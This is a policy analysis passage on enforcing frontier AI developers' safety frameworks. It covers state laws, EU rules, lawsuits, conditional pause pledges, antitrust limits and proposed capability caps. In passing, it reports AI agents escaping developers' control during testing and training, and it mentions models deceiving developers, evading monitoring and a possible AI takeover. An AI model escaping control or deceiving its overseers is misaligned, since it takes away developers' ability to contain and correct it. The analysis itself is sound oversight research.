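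FINRA's power depends on federal law, which requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. An expelled firm loses its business. Under a purely voluntary scheme, a developer facing an expensive pause could resign instead. In the example, the developer would comply only if resigning cost it more than $1 billion, which might happen if large customers or insurers refused to deal with non-members. Otherwise, the scheme may go unenforced, as with Responsible Care, where the chemical industry's association could expel members but never did.

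The small number of frontier developers would also make it harder for a standards body to discipline its members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. If five AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, expelling one would remove a fifth of its income. The other four would be that company's closest competitors, so they might welcome a penalty that slowed it down, or they might prefer lenient rules because any of them could be next. Directors from outside the industry and guaranteed funding would help with both problems.

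The body would also need standards to enforce. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI, covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. That is a sensible place to begin, but it doesn't settle how safe a model has to be. A standards body could start by requiring companies to meet such conditions and to answer every adverse finding in public, then gain the power to halt a model once the tests are reliable enough to justify it.

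## Enforcement by law

A developer cannot opt out of a statute the way it can resign from a voluntary standards body. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, as well as publish them and describe them truthfully. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that also require developers to follow their frameworks. But all three laws bind a developer only to the current version of its framework, which it may replace at any time.

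### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

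The framework required by SB 53 must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law doesn't set any threshold or safeguard itself. A developer could meet this requirement without promising to pause.

A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or its management of catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, whereas unions could bring claims themselves under the Bangladesh Accord.

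SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Attorney General therefore depends heavily on what companies publish and what their staff report. SB 53 bans contracts that stop employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents from reporting violations to the Attorney General. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

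About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed the first breach by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

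In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It should be easier to prove that a document is missing than that a disputed reading of a framework is correct.

The Hugging Face attack in July fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The requested changes would make developers monitor those models and protect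 them better, but would not make a framework any harder to amend.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly stricter about content, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

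A new office in New York's financial services department can write rules under the act. The act specifically lets the office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but does not explicitly let it set minimum safeguards.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the act goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audits begin in 2028 and that the penalties match New York's.

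The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, prohibits the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework, and explains any material deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This should make breaches easier to discover. But the auditor checks the company against its current framework, so a company that weakened its framework and followed the weaker version could pass.

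### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet that duty. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable (artificialintelligenceact.eu). When they change the framework, they must record how and why.

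*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the AI Act by means other than the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

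| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Amending the framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Record reasons; must stay state of the art |
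| Compliance audit | None | None | Yearly, independent | None, but outside tests of many models |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Among these regimes, only the EU's has a safety standard outside the developer's own text. A company could delete the main safeguards from its framework, give its reasons and still satisfy SB 53's rule on amendments. In the EU, the weakened framework might no longer be state of the art, and the AI Act would still require the company to reduce the risk. However, "state of the art" and "acceptable" are vague, and the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do, so the standard could fall if they all weakened their frameworks. CSET, a research centre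 at Georgetown University, is more hopeful and thinks the chapter may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

### The amendment gap

Under each of the three state laws, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice. If it then follows the new version, it has not broken the duty to comply with its framework, even if it removed the promise that people cared about most.

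The 30 days also create some uncertainty about which version of a framework applies before a change is published. Suppose a developer weakens its framework on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied on 2 March because it was the published one, and the developer could reply that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change.

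Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026 and published its reasons the same day, so the withdrawal would have satisfied the amendment rule even if its Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework. Critics of OpenAI have also accepted that a developer may change its rules before a release. The law would have allowed OpenAI to update its plan before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the company had neither done so nor admitted departing from the plan.

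The invented example shows why larger fines alone would not close this gap. In units of $100 million, keeping the promise costs the developer 24, and breaking it costs 14 plus any fine. Suppose openly revising the promise does half as much damage to the developer's reputation as breaking it. Revising then costs 4 in reputation and 6 in harm, for a total of 10. If the fine is certain, the developer faces these costs.

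| Fine for a breach | Keep the promise | Break it | Revise it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 24 | 14.01 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| $10 billion | 24 | 114 | 10 |

Revising the promise is the cheapest option in every row. The law would have to make revision more expensive too, for instance by delaying when a revision takes effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. If the developer has to hold the model back until then, and each week of delay costs 2, a notice period of more than seven weeks makes revising cost more than 24. The developer would then keep its promise, provided the fine for a breach was above $1 billion.

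A developer that saw the problem coming could announce the revision early and let the seven weeks pass while it finished the model. The notice period would therefore need to be longer, perhaps as long as the time from the start of training to release. The rule could apply only to changes that weaken a framework, so that developers could still tighten theirs at once.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

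Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic said this would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

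There is a reasonable case for keeping voluntary safety policies separate from legal requirements. If a company could be fined for missing any goal in its safety policy, it would have a reason to publish fewer and easier goals. A voluntary policy also lets the company try safeguards that may turn out to be useless.

But the separation means the duty to comply probably applies only to the compliance framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California could not easily fine it for failing to follow its framework. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework was designed to be easy to satisfy.

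Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The word "quietly" is accurate because the law requires developers to explain publicly when they abandon a commitment, but does not stop them from abandoning it. SB 53 may not require an explanation if the commitment appears only in a developer's voluntary policy.

The voluntary policy still has some legal weight. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed in a voluntary risk report that it was using a safeguard it had switched off, the Attorney General could sue. The statute also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description, so the Attorney General could argue that Anthropic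 has two frameworks and must follow both. Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has designated which one.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. A fine of $1 million would equal roughly eight minutes of that revenue. In the example, where a week's delay costs $200 million, the fine would equal the cost of about 50 minutes of delay.

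The total fine depends on how courts count violations, which the state laws don't specify. If each day of non-compliance counted separately, fines would reach the missing $1 billion after 1,000 days in California and 334 days in New York or Illinois. This assumes the developer is certain it would have to pay. If it thought there was only an even chance, the expected fines would take about twice as long to reach that amount.

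The maximum European fine is much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size would make the promise in the example worth keeping if the company had at least a 50% chance of paying it. But the law bases the fine on the preceding year's revenue, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

A successful prosecution could harm a developer beyond the fine. An official finding would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation, and it could make the developer forfeit a bond or lose an insurance policy if it had agreed to such terms.

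### Suits for deception

Officials and private groups can also use consumer-deception law, which doesn't depend on a safety framework. Under that law, amending a policy doesn't excuse a company's earlier false statement.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53's penalty section. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation.

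These are allegations, but they show what the older laws can add. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim. The unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400,000 violations could bring penalties of up to $1 billion. A court can also order a company to change its conduct. If the nuisance claim succeeds, the court will decide what OpenAI must do to remove the danger, and OpenAI will not be able to change that order itself.

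Four advocacy groups used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalty, though this may not stop the groups from relying on the duties SB 53 creates, because they seek an injunction. But private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear is a future catastrophe.

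Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). That case concerns a product already in use, so victims and losses are easier to identify.

Deception law works best against insincere companies. A developer that claims to have safeguards it lacks, or makes a promise it never intends to keep, has misled people from the start. A developer that meant its promise and later changed its mind is much harder to sue, because its original statement was true. Deception law therefore does little about time inconsistency. It may also encourage companies to publish less detail, since a vague assurance is harder to prove false than a specific one.

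### Claims by shareholders

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a company's public offering can recover losses if its registration statement contained a material misstatement, without proving that the company intended to mislead them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November listing, so a fall of about 1.2% in the value of those shares would be a loss of $1 billion. If buyers could trace that loss to a false description of Anthropic's safeguards in the registration statement, their claim would equal the missing $1 billion in the example.

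However, securities law compensates investors when the share price falls. It does not compensate the public for being put in danger. If breaking a pledge brought a model to market sooner and the share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to recover. A company can also protect itself by warning investors that it may change its safety policy. American courts often treat general ethical commitments as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors through its ethics code, which its chief executive had violated. A specific claim about a current safeguard, such as how many internal systems it covers, would give shareholders a stronger case than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

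### The federal bills of December 2026

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would replace developers' own standards.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but amending its own safety framework would not free a developer from the government's power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. A developer could still rewrite its framework, but doing so would not secure approval.

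The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would raise h, the developer's share of the harm. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, the state laws would remain the main American constraint until 2028.

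The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. But Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House had recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a future Congress could remove a developer's legal duty to follow its framework.

### The case against rigid rules

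Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 isn't prescriptive. He believes the technology changes too fast for legislators to identify the best safety standards, and that technologists should lead. Anthropic similarly wants federal rules that don't "lock in specific technical approaches".

The history of company frameworks gives some support to the concern that laws could lock in flawed standards. A statute that copied Anthropic's early policy might have required security that RAND thought no company could yet achieve. One that copied xAI's limit on dishonesty would have enforced a test with little connection to catastrophe. California's legislators evidently expect their definitions to become outdated, because SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover.

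Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but denies that companies must therefore write their own. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. Such bodies could update their methods faster than a legislature could update the law, though competition for clients might tempt them to be lenient.

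A law can also let developers choose their safeguards but set strict rules for changing them. It could require a notice period, or an independent body's approval before any safeguard is weakened. Legislators would not need to know which safeguards work. One serious drawback is that a developer might have to keep a safeguard for months after discovering that it was useless. An emergency exception would help, as long as someone other than the developer decided what counted as an emergency.

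Even the present disclosure laws may face constitutional challenges. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech and forces developers to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks companies could raise similar arguments against future transparency laws, although OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the training-data law without suing. The compelled-speech argument would be weaker against a law requiring particular safeguards, because it would regulate what developers do more than what they say.

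## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

If a law made every developer hold back dangerous models, none of them would fall behind by obeying it. Without such a law, a developer can seek similar protection through a conditional pledge, a promise to hold back if its rivals do too. The competitor clauses in company frameworks, by contrast, let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless.

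### When the condition helps

In the invented example, keeping the promise costs the developer 24, in units of $100 million. Suppose the safeguards and delay account for 10, and the other 14 comes from losing ground to a rival that doesn't pause. If the rival pauses too, the cost C falls to 10. The developer would lose 14 by breaking its promise (8 in reputation and 6 in harm), so the promise now seems worth keeping.

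But the rival's pause also tempts a developer to carry on, because it would then get ahead. The table shows what company A gains or loses when it competes with an identical company, B. Each company loses 6 for every dangerous model, including the other's, because an accident at one would also damage the other's business. A company loses 8 in reputation only if it carries on while the other pauses.

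| A | B | A's result if a lead is worth 3 | A's result if a lead is worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | −10 | −10 |
| Carries on | Pauses | −11 | 0 |
| Pauses | Carries on | −30 | −30 |
| Carries on | Carries on | −12 | −12 |

If a lead is worth 3, company A does best by pausing when company B pauses and racing when B races. Both a joint pause and a race are stable. A conditional pledge can help the companies reach the better outcome, a joint pause, because neither has to risk losing 30 by pausing alone.

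If a lead is worth 14, A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither pauses, so the condition is never met and neither breaks its word. Both lose 12, although both would have preferred to lose 10.

A joint pause is stable only if a lead is worth less than 4. Otherwise the companies need a penalty for breaking the pledge. With a lead worth 14, the penalty would have to exceed 10, or $1 billion, the same penalty the developer needed to make an unconditional promise credible. Making the pledge conditional on rivals therefore reduces the necessary penalty only if the gain from getting ahead is smaller than the loss from falling behind.

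### Whether a rival would stop

Karnofsky thinks frontier developers are in the less hopeful position today, with some companies ready to take advantage of a rival's pause whatever happens. If he is right, a company that promises to pause when everyone else does will never have to pause. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did in August 2026, which gives Karnofsky's view some support.

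The opposing argument is that payoffs change as the danger grows. In the example, if each dangerous model reduced both companies' payoffs by more than 16 instead of 6, A would prefer to pause when B paused, even with a lead worth 14. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding about restraint when risk is high.

Developers have also accepted some delays without waiting for one another. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later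 ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

These decisions count against the view that developers always gain by going faster. But each company could end its delay whenever it chose, so Karnofsky may still be right about long pauses. A better test would be a specific offer to stop, with terms that a rival could accept or refuse.

### What the pledge has to specify

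Rivals need a shared trigger, so that each knows when its duty begins. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how to define the work an agreement should restrict. Under a good definition, the restriction should substantially slow AI progress even if companies relabel their projects to escape it, and experts should be able to agree on what it covers. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but that would stop companies from spending the freed computing power on safety research. Westover and Sheffield would still rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

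The pledge also has to specify how the pause starts. If A waits to see B pause and B waits to see A pause, neither will start. A common starting date would solve this. So would having one company pause briefly and extend the pause only if the other joins.

Each company must then be able to check that the other has stopped. In the example, suppose the lead of 14 builds up evenly over an eleven-week pause, and B restarts as soon as it discovers that A is cheating. A then loses 8 in reputation and 12 from the two dangerous models. A would gain from cheating only if it went undetected for almost eight weeks, so auditors who could reliably expose it within seven weeks would make the pause stable without a fine.

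Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. This could make restraint easier to verify and also cheaper, because the company could earn money with computers that would otherwise stand idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over.

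The pledge must cover enough developers to matter, but a condition that requires all of them to comply is hard to meet. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41%. A condition that requires only three is more likely to be met, but the participants could then face competition from a fourth rival that doesn't comply.

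### Competition law

Rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if their purpose is safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals that agree to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

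Developers would have a better legal case for common safety standards that left each company free to compete within them than for an agreement to pause. Courts generally weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. Each developer may also pause on its own, even if it expects others to do the same, as long as they have not agreed to it.

A public promise that depends on what rivals do can come close to illegal collusion. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts that the company would raise its prices but would return to its old strategy if its only rival did not respond in kind. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model if its rivals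 do the same has a much better justification, but it is conditional in the same way.

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring the pause or exempting it from antitrust law, and companies may legally lobby together for such a law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements whose participants have a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court said in a 1940 case against oil companies that informal approval from officials is not enough, so a president's praise for a pact would not protect the companies that sign it.

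### Four arrangements, measured against these requirements

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who checks | Who takes part | Important terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments tied to competitors | A highly capable model, plus evidence about rivals | Anthropic | Anthropic | "Significant lead", "soon", "strong evidence" |
| White House Joint Commitment | None announced | Outside auditors and board committees | Six American companies | What follows a bad audit |
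| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | A shared measure of capability | Nobody named | Every frontier developer, if willing | The first limit, the penalty |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | None yet | Unspecified independent checks | Governments | What each country must do |

Anthropic's commitments and the Joint Commitment carry less legal risk than a joint pause, because neither requires rivals to stop together. OpenAI's proposed limits would carry more legal risk if companies adopted them by agreement. Governments could avoid this risk by writing the terms of the Manchester Compact into law.

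### Anthropic's commitments tied to competitors

Anthropic has three commitments that depend on what rivals do, in an appendix to its policy. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies only while a pause would set the company back relatively little.

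Anthropic's closest commitment to "we will if they will" applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay its own work if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its work.

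None of this obliges Anthropic to pause when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when a pause would set it back most. One careless competitor is enough to suspend its commitment to match the others' safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision open.

The trigger is also demanding. If AI systems normally became nine times more powerful in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, Anthropic would require roughly an 81-fold gain to conclude that progress had doubled. In July 2026 it added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

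Anthropic decides whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough to trigger its commitment, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. A rival that wanted to trigger the commitment would not know what evidence to give Anthropic.

There is one internal check on comparisons with rivals. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead rests in major part on the fact that rivals' models already create much of the danger. This lets the trust veto decisions that use a common excuse for lowering safeguards, though it will usually be the company's managers who say how much the comparison mattered.

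### From endorsements of pacing to the Joint Commitment

Several developers spoke in favour of slower progress in 2026. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said pacing AI did not mean stopping. Amodei called for a "speed limit". These statements endorse a policy, but a rival cannot accept them as offers because they don't specify what the speaker's own company would stop doing or what others would have to do first.

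The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord of 29 September, went further because rivals signed the same document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, submit to outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls.

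This is a joint pledge more than a conditional one, since no company's duty under the announced terms depends on what another company does. It gains credibility mainly because all six companies accept similar burdens at the same time, though these are small compared with the burden of a pause.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. According to Duball, he did not mention the FTC, which can also act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

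The announcement also does not specify which findings would require a company to act. Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's limited access for outside assessors plausibly satisfied the accord, which suggests that its wording gives companies a lot of freedom. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but sees unanswered questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation, though Duball reports that Trump still opposes such laws.

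### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while continuing to build smarter AI. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are necessary so that careful companies are not left behind.

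Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word or part of a word that actually comes next, its average loss over N predictions is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives the right answers probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower figure means better predictions, so a limit would stop developers from going below a certain perplexity until they met the safety requirement.

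OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure the week before and published the company's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic's chief scientist responded "in kind" with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December. The companies exchanged this sensitive information within two weeks and without a contract. The exchange is a modest example of rivals matching each other's restraint, though holding back a model would be a much greater sacrifice.

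Kaplan was willing to collaborate on shared measures but had three objections to relying on perplexity. One was that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) report his comparison of OpenAI's older models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
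|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, at almost no cost. He also worried that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

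In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example of gaming. A model that can never write the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several words at once.

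Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause and save them up. A company that broke the agreement could then quickly get to where it would have been without the pause. In the payoff table, a lead becomes more valuable the longer the pause lasts, so an agreement that was stable at first might not remain so. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

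They nevertheless support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party settles disputes. An incomplete limit would still slow progress, and developers could improve it later. This seems to be a fair answer to Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, but a weaker one to his concern that the limit would push developers towards a riskier method. Kaplan suggests also measuring a finished model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would make the trigger harder to game, but would give rivals more to argue about.

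OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until the companies settle those terms, outsiders cannot tell when the commitment would require OpenAI to stop.

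### Britain's Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

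Because the G20 includes China, the compact could cover American developers' Chinese rivals, which did not sign the White House accord. But G20 governments usually agree by consensus on texts that are not legally binding. A country that feared falling behind could insist on vague wording or sign and then do little.

For now the compact only lists subjects. Burnham has not defined what would count as human control, what level of capability would trigger a duty, or how one country could inspect another's developers. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British developers may not face new duties until other governments have agreed on theirs.
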